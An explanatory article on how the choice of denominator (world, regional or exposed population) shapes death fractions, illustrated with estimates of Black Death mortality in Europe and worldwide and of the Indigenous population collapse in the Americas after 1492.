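# World, regional or exposed population: choosing the denominator for death fractions

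## What a death fraction measures

A death fraction is the number of deaths from an event over a stated period, divided by a stated population. A million deaths would be half the population of a country of two million but only 0.1% of a country of a billion, a difference that the death toll alone doesn't show. Historians use death fractions to compare wars and epidemics in societies of very different sizes, and epidemiologists use similar measures to assess how dangerous a disease is. People who estimate the chance of future disasters use death fractions as evidence of how bad past disasters have been.

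People who quote a death fraction often don't say which population they chose as the denominator. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the toll of the Black Death, the plague of 1346–1353, at about 50 million deaths, or 50–60% of Europe's population, and notes that no comprehensive estimate exists for the world. Elsewhere, the article gives the figure as "more than half of the population" without mentioning Europe.

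### Three denominators

Suppose a disease reaches an island of 10,000 people and kills 2,000 of them within a year. The island belongs to a region of 1 million people, in a world of 1 billion. The death fraction is then 20% of the island's population, 0.2% of the region's, or 0.0002% of the world's.

| Fraction | Deaths divided by | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World share | everyone alive at the time (1 billion) | 0.0002% | How much of humanity died? |
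| Regional share | the population of a named region (1 million) | 0.2% | What did this society suffer? |
| Exposed death rate | the exposed population (10,000) | 20% | How deadly was the cause to the people it could reach? |

The world share suits questions about humanity as a whole, but deaths in small places barely affect it. If the disease had killed every islander, the world share would still be only 0.001%. The regional share bears on whether a society can keep functioning, since harvests, courts and armies belong to societies. Its weakness is that it depends on a border drawn for other reasons. If the island is treated as its own region, the regional share rises from 0.2% to 20% with the same number of deaths.

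The exposed death rate depends on who counts as exposed. The exposed population is everyone the cause of death could have reached during the event, whether or not it harmed them. Epidemiologists use two similar but narrower concepts. *Measures of Risk*, a textbook lesson from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, defines the "population at risk" as everyone who could get the disease and so be counted in the numerator. For ovarian cancer, that strictly includes only women who still have their ovaries. CDC's *Glossary* describes an exposed group as people who have had contact with a suspected cause or have a characteristic that may contribute to the illness. An islander immune from an earlier outbreak is in the exposed population but not in the population at risk. An islander who happened never to meet a sick neighbour is also in the exposed population,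 despite having had no contact with the disease. Leaving out either group shrinks the denominator and raises the death rate.

The choice of denominator can change a fraction considerably. *Measures of Risk* gives an example with illnesses instead of deaths. In a community of 1,000 people, 18 people in 18 different households came down with shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, and soon afterwards 17 others in those households did too. Those 17 people are 1.7% of the community but 25% of the 68 people who shared a home with one of the original patients. The 1.7% is useful for planning the town's hospital beds, but someone living with a patient needs the 25%.

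### How the exposed death rate becomes a world share

A short piece of algebra ties the largest of the three fractions to the smallest. The world share is deaths divided by world population. Multiply and divide by the exposed population, which changes nothing, and regroup:

deaths ÷ world population = (deaths ÷ exposed population) × (exposed population ÷ world population)

The first bracket is the exposed death rate. The second is the reach, meaning the share of humanity that the cause could have got to. So:

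**world share = exposed death rate × reach**

On the island this gives 20% × 0.001% = 0.0002%, as in the table. The identity is exact as long as everyone in the death count also belongs to the exposed population. The regional share is calculated the same way. The island holds 1% of the region's people, so the share is 20% × 1% = 0.2%.

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so the world share can never be larger than the reach. Very different events can have the same world share. A cause that could reach all 1 billion people and killed one in 500,000 of them would kill 2,000 people, the same 0.0002% as the island disease. But if the island disease escaped and still killed a fifth of the people it could reach, it could kill 200 million. Whether it would still kill a fifth is a separate, empirical question, because populations elsewhere may have more immunity or better nursing.

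With an epidemic, the exposed death rate splits once more. The attack rate is the share of an exposed population that becomes infected, and the case fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. Infections cancel when the two are multiplied, so:

**exposed death rate = attack rate × case fatality rate**

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 islanders caught the disease and 2,000 of those died. The attack rate is 80% and the case fatality rate is 25%. Multiplying them gives the exposed death rate, 20%. A disease that infected only 2,500 islanders and killed 2,000 of them would have the same exposed death rate, but with a 25% attack rate and an 80% case fatality rate. Quarantine would mainly lower the attack rate, and treatment the case fatality rate, so two epidemics with equal exposed death rates can call for different responses.

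The two rates are easy to confuse because people use both in ordinary speech to describe "how bad" a disease is. *Measures of Risk* includes an example of each. At a company picnic, 30 of the 99 people who ate the potato salad fell ill. That is an attack rate of 30.3%, which doesn't show whether anyone died. In a hepatitis A outbreak that investigators traced to a restaurant's green onions, 3 of 555 patients died. The case fatality rate was 0.5%, calculated only from people who fell ill, so it doesn't show how many diners escaped infection.

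Because the number of infections cancels out, the exposed death rate can be calculated from just the number of dead and the number exposed. This often makes it the safer figure for the distant past, since mild infections often go uncounted, and in historical epidemics nearly all of them did. If the island's doctor noticed only 4,000 of the 8,000 infections, the attack rate would appear to be 40% instead of 80%, and the case fatality rate 50% instead of 25%, but their product would still be 20%.

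### Deaths and population that do not match

A death fraction is misleading when the deaths and the population are counted over different places. Suppose that the island disease also killed 600 people on the mainland, and that a chronicler recorded 2,600 deaths "in the region". Dividing 2,600 by the island's 10,000 people gives 26%, which is not the death rate of either the island or the region.

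The date of the population count can also distort a death fraction, though less visibly. Health statisticians usually divide a year's deaths by the population at the middle of the year. This is harmless in ordinary times, because the population barely changes, but in a catastrophe it can give an impossible result. If 9,000 of the 10,000 islanders had died, the population halfway between start and finish would be 5,500, and the death fraction would come to 164%. For events that kill a large part of a population, the denominator has to be the number of people alive at the start.

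Mismatched dates also appear in published work. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC and rescaled each to today's population. The Antonine plague of 165–180, for example, killed an estimated 7.5 million of the 202 million people alive then, or 3.7%, which would be about 283 million people now. But their table lists a world population of 1,654 million for an epidemic that began in 1915 and 2,307 million for the influenza of 1918. The world did not gain 650 million people in three years, and the true figure for 1918 lay between the two. On their middle estimate of 58.5 million influenza deaths, the world share is 2.5% with the larger population and 3.5% with the smaller. The error doesn't affect their main statistical results, which use the raw death tolls, but it does affect world shares taken from the table.

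### Decades of deaths over one year's population

The same table has an entry for the third plague pandemic, dated 1855 to 1960, with 18.5 million deaths in a world population of 1,263 million, or about 1.5%. Using the table's 1957 population of 2,948 million instead lowers the share to 0.6%. Neither figure is the share of a real group of people who faced the plague together, because by 1957 later generations had mostly replaced the people alive in 1855.

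If deaths over many years are divided by the population at one time, the fraction can grow without limit as the period lengthens. For example, if malaria kills 12 people a year in a village of 1,000 and births replace them, the deaths after a century will total 1,200, or 120% of the population, even though the village never shrank.

Long events also rank higher this way. *Ranking Historic Atrocities* (2016) reproduces a list in which the psychologist Steven Pinker scaled historical death tolls up to the world population of the mid-20th century. The An Lushan revolt in 8th-century China, which lasted eight years, ranks first with the equivalent of 429 million dead. The Mideast slave trade ranks third with 132 million, but its deaths accumulated from the 7th century to the 19th.

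The remedy is to divide by time as well as population. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) divide an epidemic's deaths by the world population at its start and then by its duration in years. They put the 1918–1920 influenza at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. The same formula gives about 0.14 for the plague figures above, roughly a fortieth of the influenza rate. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* uses a similar measure for wars and atrocities in each century, with 3.1 deaths per 100,000 people per year in the 5th century BC and 11.2 in the 3rd. A yearly rate can make a long event look mild in every year even if it killed more people than a short one, so for long events it makes sense to give the total and the duration next to the rate.

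### A boundary drawn after the event

Suppose 1,900 of the island's 2,000 deaths occurred in two harbour villages with a combined population of 2,000. A writer describing "the affected villages" can report that the disease killed 95% of the inhabitants. If the writer includes only the households in which everybody died, the figure is 100%. All these counts are accurate, but drawing the boundary around the deaths pushes the fraction towards 100%, whatever the disease.

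Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy and encounter it mostly in reports of cancer clusters. An abstract from the annual meeting of the Clinical Oncology Society of Australia, COSA (2015), describes a Texan who fires several shots at the side of a barn, paints a target around the holes and claims to be a marksman. CDC's *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations* warns that changing the area of interest can create a cluster by accident. Changing the area can also hide a cluster, as when the two villages are counted as part of a region of a million people.

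The remedy is to define the exposed population by how the cause reaches people, before counting deaths. *Disease Clusters*, a training text from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), puts the steps in that order, defining the population at risk before working out how many cases it would normally have. CDC's guidelines allow the route of exposure alone to set the study area, so the study area for an incinerator can follow its smoke across county lines. On the island, if the disease passed from person to person and people moved freely between villages, all 10,000 were exposed and the death fraction is 20%. If the disease came from a well that served only the harbour, the exposed population is everyone who drank from that well, including survivors, and a death fraction near 95% may be accurate.

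For a historical event, nobody can set the population boundary before knowing where the deaths occurred, but an analyst can base it on other evidence, such as shipping records, quarantine dates, or the year of the last outbreak that left people immune. Even then, the choice of case can reintroduce the fallacy of fitting the boundary to the deaths. If a disease reached fifty islands and historians studied only the worst-hit one, its death fraction of 20% would be correct for that island but a poor guide to the other forty-nine.

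### Past disasters as base rates

This matters to forecasters because they use past disasters to estimate base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened before, used as a first estimate of how often it will happen again. If a river has flooded in five of the last hundred years, the base rate is 5% a year, which a forecaster then adjusts for a new dam or a wetter climate.

Marani and colleagues built a base rate of this kind from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and the frequency of outbreaks in recent decades. They estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza now has a 0.25% chance of occurring in any given year, or once in 400 years on average. If that chance stayed constant, it would come to about 22% over a century. If outbreaks were as frequent as they were around 1918, the average interval would be 91 years. The measure has world population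 in its denominator, so a pathogen that killed a fifth of the people on one small island would barely register. It reflects an epidemic's effect on humanity as a whole, not how lethal a disease can be to the people it reaches.

Death fractions in the same list are not comparable if they use different denominators. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts an engineered disease as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the global population. A forecaster who wants the historical frequency of such events needs world shares, because an event that killed 50% of a region's population did not necessarily kill 10% of the world's. The numerator can also be unreliable. The An Lushan revolt would pass the 10% threshold if it killed 36 million people, about a sixth of humanity, but as The China Project's *The end of China’s golden age* points out, that toll rests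 on disputed census records.

The frequency of events larger than any on record is harder to estimate, because it has to come from a curve fitted to smaller ones. Cirillo and Taleb concluded from their 72 epidemics that the distribution of deaths is "fat-tailed", meaning that the probability of larger tolls falls so slowly that a few giant events dominate the total. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found the result inconclusive, because a curve without a fat tail could fit the data equally well. The two curves can still give very different probabilities for an epidemic worse than any in the data.

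## The Black Death in Europe and the world

Plague is a bacterial disease of wild rodents, and people catch it mainly from fleas that leave dying rats. In *The Black Death*, Benedictow traces the epidemic of 1346–1353 to the steppe north of the Caspian and Black Seas. In the autumn of 1346 it broke out in a Mongol army besieging Kaffa, an Italian trading station in the Crimea. Italian ships took it to Constantinople in 1347 and then to Mediterranean ports. By 1353 it had reached North Africa, the Middle East and Moscow.

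Estimates of the share of Europe's population that died rely on patchy local records. Estimating the world share also requires a guess about Asia, where historians have found hardly any records of plague deaths from those years.

### Estimates for Europe

Historians used to agree that the Black Death killed 20–30% of Europe's population, but according to the Norwegian historian Ole Benedictow, they had only a few studies of ordinary people to go on before 1960. The estimates have risen since. In *Measuring the Black Death*, Dattani compares three recent ones. In 2019 the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama estimated that 38.75% of Western Europe's population died, using data from more than a hundred cities compiled by the statistician George Christakos and colleagues. In 2021 the historian John Aberth put the toll for Europe at 51–58%. Benedictow estimated 60% in his 2005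 article, and The New York Times (2022) reports that he raised this to 65% in 2021.

These figures don't all have the same denominator, since the lowest covers only Western Europe. The size of Europe's population is also uncertain. Benedictow starts from 80 million people and a death rate of 60%, which gives 48 million deaths, and he rounds this to 50 million. Our World in Data also gives 50 million deaths but equates them to 50–60% of Europe's population, which implies a population of 83 to 100 million.

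England has some of the best evidence. Belich, in *The Black Death and European Expansion*, cites a 2010 analysis of a large English database whose best guess is that the population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, or by 46%. This population loss includes missing births and migration as well as deaths, but over three years deaths must account for nearly all of it. By 1450 the population was down to 1.9 million, 60% below its 1348 level, but England had been through several more plagues by then, so the 60% overstates the toll of the Black Death alone.

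A toll of half or more also requires plague to have infected a very large share of the population. Benedictow puts the case fatality rate of bubonic plague at 80%. At that rate, plague would have had to infect 75% of Europeans to kill 60% of them, and just under half to kill 39%. Belich notes that modern outbreaks of bubonic plague have killed at most 3% of a population, which made historians uneasy even about the older estimate of 25–33% for Western Europe.

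### From tax lists and priests to death rates

Medieval governments did not count deaths, so historians infer them from lists that officials drew up for other purposes. Most are registers of householders who paid tax or rent. If a register names 1,000 householders before the plague and 550 after it, the number of names has fallen by 45%. But the people listed were mostly better-off adult men, who according to Benedictow died of plague less often than other people.

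He therefore makes two corrections. The first is for the poor, whose mortality was 5–6 points higher in the few places where registers cover everyone. They were about half the population, so this adds 2.5–3 points and raises the 45% to about 48%. The second is for women, children and servants who died in households that survived. In Tuscany the average rural household shrank from 4.5 people to 4. With both corrections, 1,000 households with 4,500 people in total became 520 households with 2,080 people, a loss of 54%.

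The household correction is easy to get wrong. Benedictow writes that mortality in whole households was 11–12.5% higher than among householders, which is the proportion by which households shrank. Adding this to the 48% as percentage points would give about 60%, some six points more than the household arithmetic supports. The method also assumes that a household died out if its name is missing from the register. Dattani points out that many people moved into empty houses or left for the towns after the plague, so some households that disappeared from one list appeared on another.

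Estimates of the death rate in San Gimignano, a self-governing Tuscan town with land around it, depend heavily on assumptions, even though its records are unusually good. In 1350 its government listed everyone aged seven and over for a salt tax. The previous list dated from 1332. Comparing the two, Aberth concluded that 52% of the population died in the Black Death, and Benedictow concluded that 60% did.

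Both figures are based on the assumption that the population had held steady for the sixteen years before the plague arrived. If it had already shrunk by 10%, the same two lists would imply that plague killed 47–56% of the people then alive. If it had grown by 10%, the range would be 56–64%. Tax evasion pushes the estimate up. Dattani mentions that households had reason to hide servants or to pass off older children as under seven, and every survivor left off the 1350 list in this way is counted as a plague death.

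Historians also estimate English mortality from the records of several dioceses, including York, Winchester, Coventry and Lincoln, which noted when a parish got a new priest. A jump in replacements suggests a jump in deaths, and Dattani reports that the method gives mortality of 40–73%. Some of the departed priests had resigned or fled, which inflates the count. Sometimes a priest and his successor both died before anyone had recorded the change, which lowers it. Priests were also a poor sample of the English population. They ate well, but they tended to be older, visited the sick and lived in houses with grain stores that attracted rats.

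Many of the numerical records come from towns, while at least three quarters of Europeans lived in the countryside. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the estimates too high or too low. Crowding and poor sanitation may have made plague worse in towns, in which case town records overstate the European toll. Benedictow argues instead that plague kills a larger share of people in the countryside, because it spreads through rats and their fleas rather than through contact between people. Belich describes mortality in the early outbreaks as similar in town and country.

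### Pollen as a check on the written record

Written sources are also missing for much of the continent. Historians have filled the gaps by assuming that places without records, such as Bohemia, suffered about as badly as the parts of England, France or Italy that have them. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tested that assumption with pollen. Pollen settles on lakes and wetlands and sinks into the mud, so a core drilled from the bottom holds a dated record of what grew nearby. Medieval grain farming took a lot of labour, so if half the workers in a region had died, farmers would have abandoned fields. The layers from the following decades should then contain less cereal pollen and more pollen from the shrubs and trees that took over.

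The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries and grouped the sites into 21 historical regions. For each type of pollen, they measured how far each sample was above or below its site's average for 1250–1450, so they could compare a lake among wheat fields with one in a forest. They then compared the century before the Black Death with the century after it, and repeatedly resampled the data to judge whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Cereals were the main indicator, with pasture plants, fast-growing trees and slow-growing trees as supporting evidence.

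Each region fell into one of four groups:

| Change in cereal pollen after 1350 | How the team interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant rise | Farming expanded, so plague mortality was limited |
| Small rise, not significant | Stability or slow growth |
| Small fall, not significant | Stagnation or some contraction, perhaps from limited deaths or economic disruption |
| Statistically significant fall | Farmland shrank, so plague mortality was high |

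The team checked the method on Sweden and Poland before applying it to all of Europe. Earlier research had found that farming and population shrank in the uplands of southern Sweden after the Black Death, whereas Poland's economy grew over the 14th century. The pollen and the receipts from Peter's pence, a tax that both countries paid to the pope, showed the same contrast.

Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia and France, and in western Germany, Greece and central Italy, which fits the written evidence of heavy mortality there. In central Italy, woodland also spread over former fields. But farming held steady or expanded in Ireland, much of Spain and large parts of central and eastern Europe. According to The New York Times, only seven of the 21 regions had a catastrophic change. The direction of change for cereals was the same in 20 of 21 regions when the comparison covered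 50 years on either side of the plague instead of 100, and in 16 of 19 regions when it covered 25.

Pollen data can't replace the 50% or 60% with a new figure, because no method yet converts pollen into numbers of people. Timothy Newfield, a co-author, told The New York Times that the team was not comfortable offering a new death toll. The records average one sample every 58 years, so the study can't separate what happened between 1347 and 1352 from the effects of the next big plague around 1360. The study also lacks data for the Low Countries and central and northern England, two of the places historians know best, because too few good enough cores exist.

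A 50% loss in the best-documented places is compatible with a much lower figure for Europe. If the seven badly hit regions lost half their people, the other fourteen lost 20%, and all the regions had equal populations, the combined toll would be 30%. This is only an illustration, since the 20% is invented and the regions' populations were far from equal.

### Objections to the pollen study

Aberth told The New York Times that the study had not changed his view that about half of Europeans died. Trade and migration connected Europe's regions closely, so he doubted that plague could have ravaged one and spared its neighbour. He also suggested that immigrants might have taken over the land of the dead and kept farming it, so that the pollen would look the same despite enormous mortality. Adam Izdebski replied that documented migration was far too small for this, and that if half the population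 had died everywhere, hundreds of thousands of immigrants would have had nowhere to come from. This reply is a good answer to the claim that mortality was uniformly high, but it is weaker against the possibility that a few regions with heavy losses drew settlers from others with lighter ones.

Daniel Curtis and colleagues objected in the journal that had published the study. They accepted that less grain pollen indicates a smaller population, but not that it necessarily indicates deaths from the Black Death. *Reply to 'Reduction in grain pollen indicates population decline'* (Izdebski, Bauch and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same issue. The original article had already conceded that later plagues might explain part of the decline. If they do, the first epidemic killed fewer people than the pollen suggests, even in the worst-hit regions, so accepting this objection would lower the European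 figure further.

Research on Hainaut, a province in what is now Belgium, gives the objection some support. Joris Roosen used an inheritance tax to measure plague deaths there and told The New York Times that several later outbreaks caused spikes in deaths as large as or larger than the Black Death's. *Assessing epidemic outbreaks in late medieval Catalonia (1348–1530)*, by Benito Monclús, Reixach Sala and colleagues, likewise argues that historians have concentrated too much on the first epidemic, and traces the later ones through town and village records across Catalonia.

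A newer study, *Black Death land abandonment drove European diversity losses* (Gordon, Fagan and colleagues, 2026), used pollen to investigate whether plant diversity rises or falls when people abandon farmland, and found a similar patchwork. It used 109 pollen records with stricter requirements for dating and sampling, and corrected for the fact that some plants shed far more pollen than others. Between the 13th and the 15th centuries, cereals declined at 32 sites and held steady or increased at 62. The other 15 had no cereals in the first place.

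Cereals declined at about a third of the sites that had any, close to the earlier study's seven regions out of 21. Both teams drew on the European Pollen Database, however, so the two results are not fully independent. The newer comparison also spans the Great Famine of 1315–1317, and cereal pollen was so scarce in the samples that chance could have put some sites in the wrong group. Gordon and colleagues assumed that a third of Europeans had died rather than estimating mortality from their data.

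### Wide spread and high local mortality

Aberth and Izdebski disagree mainly about how many places the plague struck, which is a separate question from how deadly it was in those places. In *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, Alfani (2011) measures how widely an epidemic spread by its "territorial pervasiveness", the share of all communities in an area that it affected.

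Two epidemics could each kill 1,500 of the 10,000 people in a district of 20 equal-sized villages. One reaches every village and kills 15% of the inhabitants. The other reaches only five villages but kills 60% of their inhabitants. The regional share is 15% in both cases, but pervasiveness is 100% in the first and 25% in the second. After the second epidemic, younger sons and daughters from the 15 untouched villages can take over the empty farms, whereas after the first, no village has people to spare.

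Alfani applied the idea to plagues of the 16th and 17th centuries, for which burial registers survive. He counted a parish as affected if its burials at least doubled. In the English county of Devon, 43% of parishes never had such an epidemic between 1565 and 1666. In northern Italy, only 6% avoided one between 1600 and 1657, a period about half as long. Some English villages lost a large share of their people, such as Eyam in Derbyshire, where 37–46% died in 1665–66. But plague typically killed 10–12% of an English community it reached, and most of the countryside had none at any given time, so London could replace its dead with migrants. Its population nearly tripled over the century. In Italy, whole groups of regions lost an average of 30–40% of their people and could not recover in the same way.

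Alfani concludes that pervasiveness explains more of the difference between north and south than local death rates do. But a parish where burials merely doubled counts the same as one that lost half its people, so pervasiveness has to be read together with local mortality.

The Black Death killed 52–60% of the population of San Gimignano. Estimating Europe's death rate from this figure requires knowing what share of communities had a similar epidemic. If all of them did, the European rate is also 52–60%. If 60% did and the rest escaped, it is 31–36%. Benedictow assumes that nearly all of them did. He argues that trade carried the disease even to remote hamlets, and names Iceland and Finland as the only regions that certainly escaped. The pollen evidence suggests that fewer communities were affected, or that the epidemic was much milder in many places. Alfani's own percentages can't establish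 the share affected in 1348, because he thinks that plague changed over time from a universal killer into a more selective one, which would make the 1348 epidemic more pervasive than that of 1630.

### A world share built from three regions

In *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, Fabiano estimates that the Black Death killed about 10% of humanity. He starts with Europe, using the historian Philip Ziegler's estimate that a third of the population died, which Ziegler thought could never be proved but couldn't be far wrong. Those deaths were 5.5% of the world's population, which implies that about 16.5% of the world's people lived in Europe.

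Michael Dols estimated that a third of the people of Syria and Egypt died. Fabiano applies this rate to the whole Middle East and North Africa, which adds 1.5% of humanity to the death toll. The evidence is weak, since Benedictow found no suitable sources for measuring mortality in the Muslim countries, but the region's population was small enough that an error here matters little. Even if half its people died, the 1.5% would rise only to 2.25%.

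China is the last step. Fabiano supposes that its death rate was half of Europe's, or one sixth, which adds 3%. The three parts come to 10%:

**5.5% (Europe) + 1.5% (Middle East and North Africa) + 3% (China) = 10%**

The European figure rests on hundreds of imperfect local records, and the Middle Eastern figure on a specialist's estimate for two countries. Fabiano's 3% for China is a less direct inference. He reasons that plague came from Asia and that Asia held more than half of humanity, so it was probably hit hard too. He calls the result relatively conservative because it includes no deaths in India or the rest of Asia. He also cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser, which gave a range of 5–15%. The low end assumes no deaths in Asia, which Fabiano thinks unlikely.

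### Plague in China and India

George Sussman examined the sources on the Delhi Sultanate, which ruled much of India, and on the Yuan dynasty, the Mongol rulers of China. His 2011 analysis, which Belich quotes, found no evidence of any serious epidemic in 14th-century India and "no specific evidence of plague" among China's many troubles in the same period. Belich adds that Timothy Brook, a historian of China, also doubts that bubonic plague struck the country in that century. Historians had long assumed that the Black Death devastated China and India before it reached the West. Writers in Europe and the Middle East said so at the time, and the idea seemed natural after the 19th-century plague pandemic, which started in China and killed most of its victims in China and India.

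The best evidence on the other side comes from the 13th century. Robert Hymes, a historian of China at Columbia University, found that Chinese physicians of the time described patients with buboes, the swollen lymph nodes typical of bubonic plague. University of Illinois' *U of I journal highlights new findings on the world-altering medieval plague* (2022) reports that the symptoms match those recorded in Europe a century later. *Putting Asia on the Black Death Map* connects these descriptions with epidemics that killed huge numbers of people in northern China around the time of the Mongol conquest. Other Chinese accounts of those epidemics are less helpful because they describe few symptoms and don't mention dying rodents.

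In *The Four Black Deaths*, Green uses genetic and written evidence to question the older account of a single pandemic that spread rapidly west across Asia in the 1330s and 1340s. Green argues that plague had been spreading since the Mongol expansion of the previous century. That would mean the same long pandemic reached China early, but it doesn't support Fabiano's sum, because people who died in northern China in the 1230s don't belong in a toll for 1346–1353.

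Plague was in Central Asia shortly before it reached Europe. Scientists have confirmed from excavated remains that it killed people in what is now Kyrgyzstan in the late 1330s. This puts the disease near China's western frontier at about the right time to have spread into China, but doesn't show whether it reached the crowded provinces to the east.

Much of the discussion about India depends on the account of the Moroccan traveller Ibn Battuta, who described three epidemics there and said he had witnessed one of them. *India's epidemics in the Riḥla of Ibn Baṭṭūṭa* (2023) examines whether these were plague, cholera or a misunderstanding by translators. Arabic has one word for plague, *ṭāʿūn*, and another for epidemics in general, *wabāʾ*, so translating the second as "plague" can introduce a plague outbreak that the original did not mention. *The Black Death in Medieval India* argues more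 broadly that losses on the European scale are hard to reconcile with the politics of the mid-14th century, when Indian rulers were raising armies, fighting each other and founding new states.

A lack of reports is weaker evidence against plague than a record of good health would be. Still, the Yuan and Delhi courts both left substantial written histories, and an epidemic that killed a sixth of China's population within a few years ought to have left clearer traces in them. DNA could show whether plague was present, as it did in Europe, where researchers recovered the bacterium's DNA from teeth in medieval burial sites, but it would not show how many people died. For now, the 3% figure for China is a placeholder, and zero is at least as well supported.

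### Recalculating the world share

The table keeps Fabiano's regional populations and varies the assumptions. The first two columns of results set deaths in the Middle East and North Africa at 1.5% of the world's population. In the last column, that region has the same death rate as Europe, and China has half that rate, as in Fabiano's original reasoning.

| European mortality | World share with China at 3% | World share with no deaths in China | World share if the other regions' rates move with Europe's |
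|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 33% (Fabiano) | 10.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 18.0% |

Raising the European estimate from 25% to 60% adds about six points to the world share if the other regions stay fixed. Removing China subtracts three points. The last column has the widest range because a higher European estimate there also raises the assumed toll in China, even without new evidence about China.

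These differences matter for forecasters who count past events that killed at least 10% of humanity. Without deaths in China, the Black Death passes that threshold only if European mortality was above about 52%, or about 48% if mortality in the Middle East and North Africa was as high as in Europe. Current estimates fall on both sides of these values. The estimate for Western Europe by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama would put the world share at about 8% if it applied to the whole continent, whereas Benedictow's would put it above 10%. Fabiano found no other natural catastrophe in recorded history that came close, so his list contains either one such event or none. The loss of life in the Americas after 1492, which was spread over more than a century, is a separate case.

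### The toll of 200 million

Many popular accounts put the number of deaths at 75–200 million. Fabiano divided the upper figure, which he took from Wikipedia, by the world population at the time and got 44%, which implies a population of about 455 million. He considers this result nearly impossible, and his own regional figures support that judgment.

Europe, the Middle East and North Africa together held about 96 million people, or 21% of humanity. Even if all of them had died, a toll of 200 million would require another 104 million deaths elsewhere. More realistic estimates are Benedictow's 50 million deaths for Europe and Fabiano's 1.5% of the world's population, about 7 million deaths, for the Middle East and North Africa. These leave 143 million deaths among the remaining 359 million people in the world. Plague would have had to kill 40% of them, including the inhabitants of the Americas,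 which no ship from Europe's plague ports had reached. The lower toll of 75 million is 16.5% of the world's population, which is still above every entry in the table except the one that combines 60% mortality in Europe with 30% in China.

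## The population collapse of the Americas after 1492

The Black Death lasted about seven years, but the Indigenous population of the Americas fell for more than a century after Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases arrived from Europe and Africa, while colonists fought, enslaved and displaced Indigenous people. A widely quoted estimate puts the loss by 1600 at 56 million people, or 90% of the population of the Americas and about 10% of humanity.

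The estimate comes from climate research. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere fell by 7–10 parts per million in the late 1500s and early 1600s, and Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, investigated whether plants growing back on abandoned farmland had absorbed the missing carbon. To work out how much land was abandoned, they estimated that the population fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to 6 million in 1600.

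### Estimating the population in 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. The first census of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) dates from 1508, and the first comprehensive census of Mexico from 1568. Many people had already died by then, so scholars estimate the earlier population from other evidence, such as the sizes of armies, baptism records, the remains of houses, and the goods that communities had to give their rulers as tribute.

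Each step in estimating a population from such evidence requires an assumption. Suppose a town delivered 1,000 lengths of cloth a year. If every household owed one length and had four members, the town had 4,000 people. If a fifth of the townspeople were exempt, and the remaining households each owed half a length and had five members, it had 12,500. Differences in such assumptions help explain why estimates for central Mexico run from 2.2 million to 52 million.

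Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions: the Caribbean, Mexico, Central America, the Inca territory, Amazonia, North America and the rest of the hemisphere. Without judging which estimates were right, they added up the regions in every possible combination, so a low figure for Mexico could be paired with a high one for Amazonia. This produced about 2 × 10²⁸ totals, with a median of 60.5 million and the middle half between 44.8 and 78.2 million. A second method, which sampled the combinations at random, gave 64.1 million.

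That range shows how much scholars disagree, and the true figure could easily lie outside it, because several estimates can share one weak source. Most modern figures for Hispaniola, for example, start from the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas's report that the island had 4 million people, although scholars using it have reached totals from 60,000 to 8 million.

Combining regional estimates without regard to method also makes the range of totals look narrower. Suppose a cautious method gives 5 million people for each of two regions, and a bold method gives 25 million for each. A scholar who uses one method for both regions gets a total of either 10 or 50 million. If either estimate for one region can be paired with either estimate for the other, the four totals are 10, 30, 30 and 50 million, so half of them are 30 million, which neither method supports. Scholars tend to use the same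 method across regions, so their regional estimates are often all too high or all too low.

### The count for 1600 and the missing world total

The team could not repeat this procedure for the end of the period, because they found only seven regional estimates for 1600–1650 and none for Amazonia. Instead, they used the median of existing estimates for the whole hemisphere, 6 million. Subtracting that from 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million, or 90%. Their range of 87–92% reflects only the uncertainty about the 1492 population. Published estimates of the surviving population between 1600 and 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, which would put the loss from 60.5 million at 93% and 76% respectively.

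The more familiar figure of 56 million appears in the paper's highlights, which New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019) reproduces. It also appears in the team's summary for general readers, The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*. The difference from 54.5 million is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

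The source of the 10% is harder to establish, because neither the paper nor the summary gives a world population. If 56 million people were 10% of humanity, the world population was about 560 million, and the paper's 54.5 million would be 9.7% of it. Fabiano's calculation for the Black Death implied a world population of about 455 million in the 1340s. With that denominator, the same loss would be 12%.

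A second 10% figure is easy to confuse with the first. *How Colonization of the Americas Killed 90 Percent of Their Indigenous People* (YES! Magazine, 2019) gives 10% as the share of the world's population that lived in the Americas before the collapse. If 90% of them died, the deaths amounted to 9% of the world's population. The two figures are close only because the regional loss was nearly total.

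### Population loss and deaths

Koch and colleagues write that 54.5 million people died, but they calculated that figure by subtracting the population in 1600 from the population in 1492. Almost everyone alive in 1492 had died by 1600, whatever the cause, and the 6 million people then living were mostly their grandchildren and later descendants. The difference between the two populations depends on births and migration as well as deaths.

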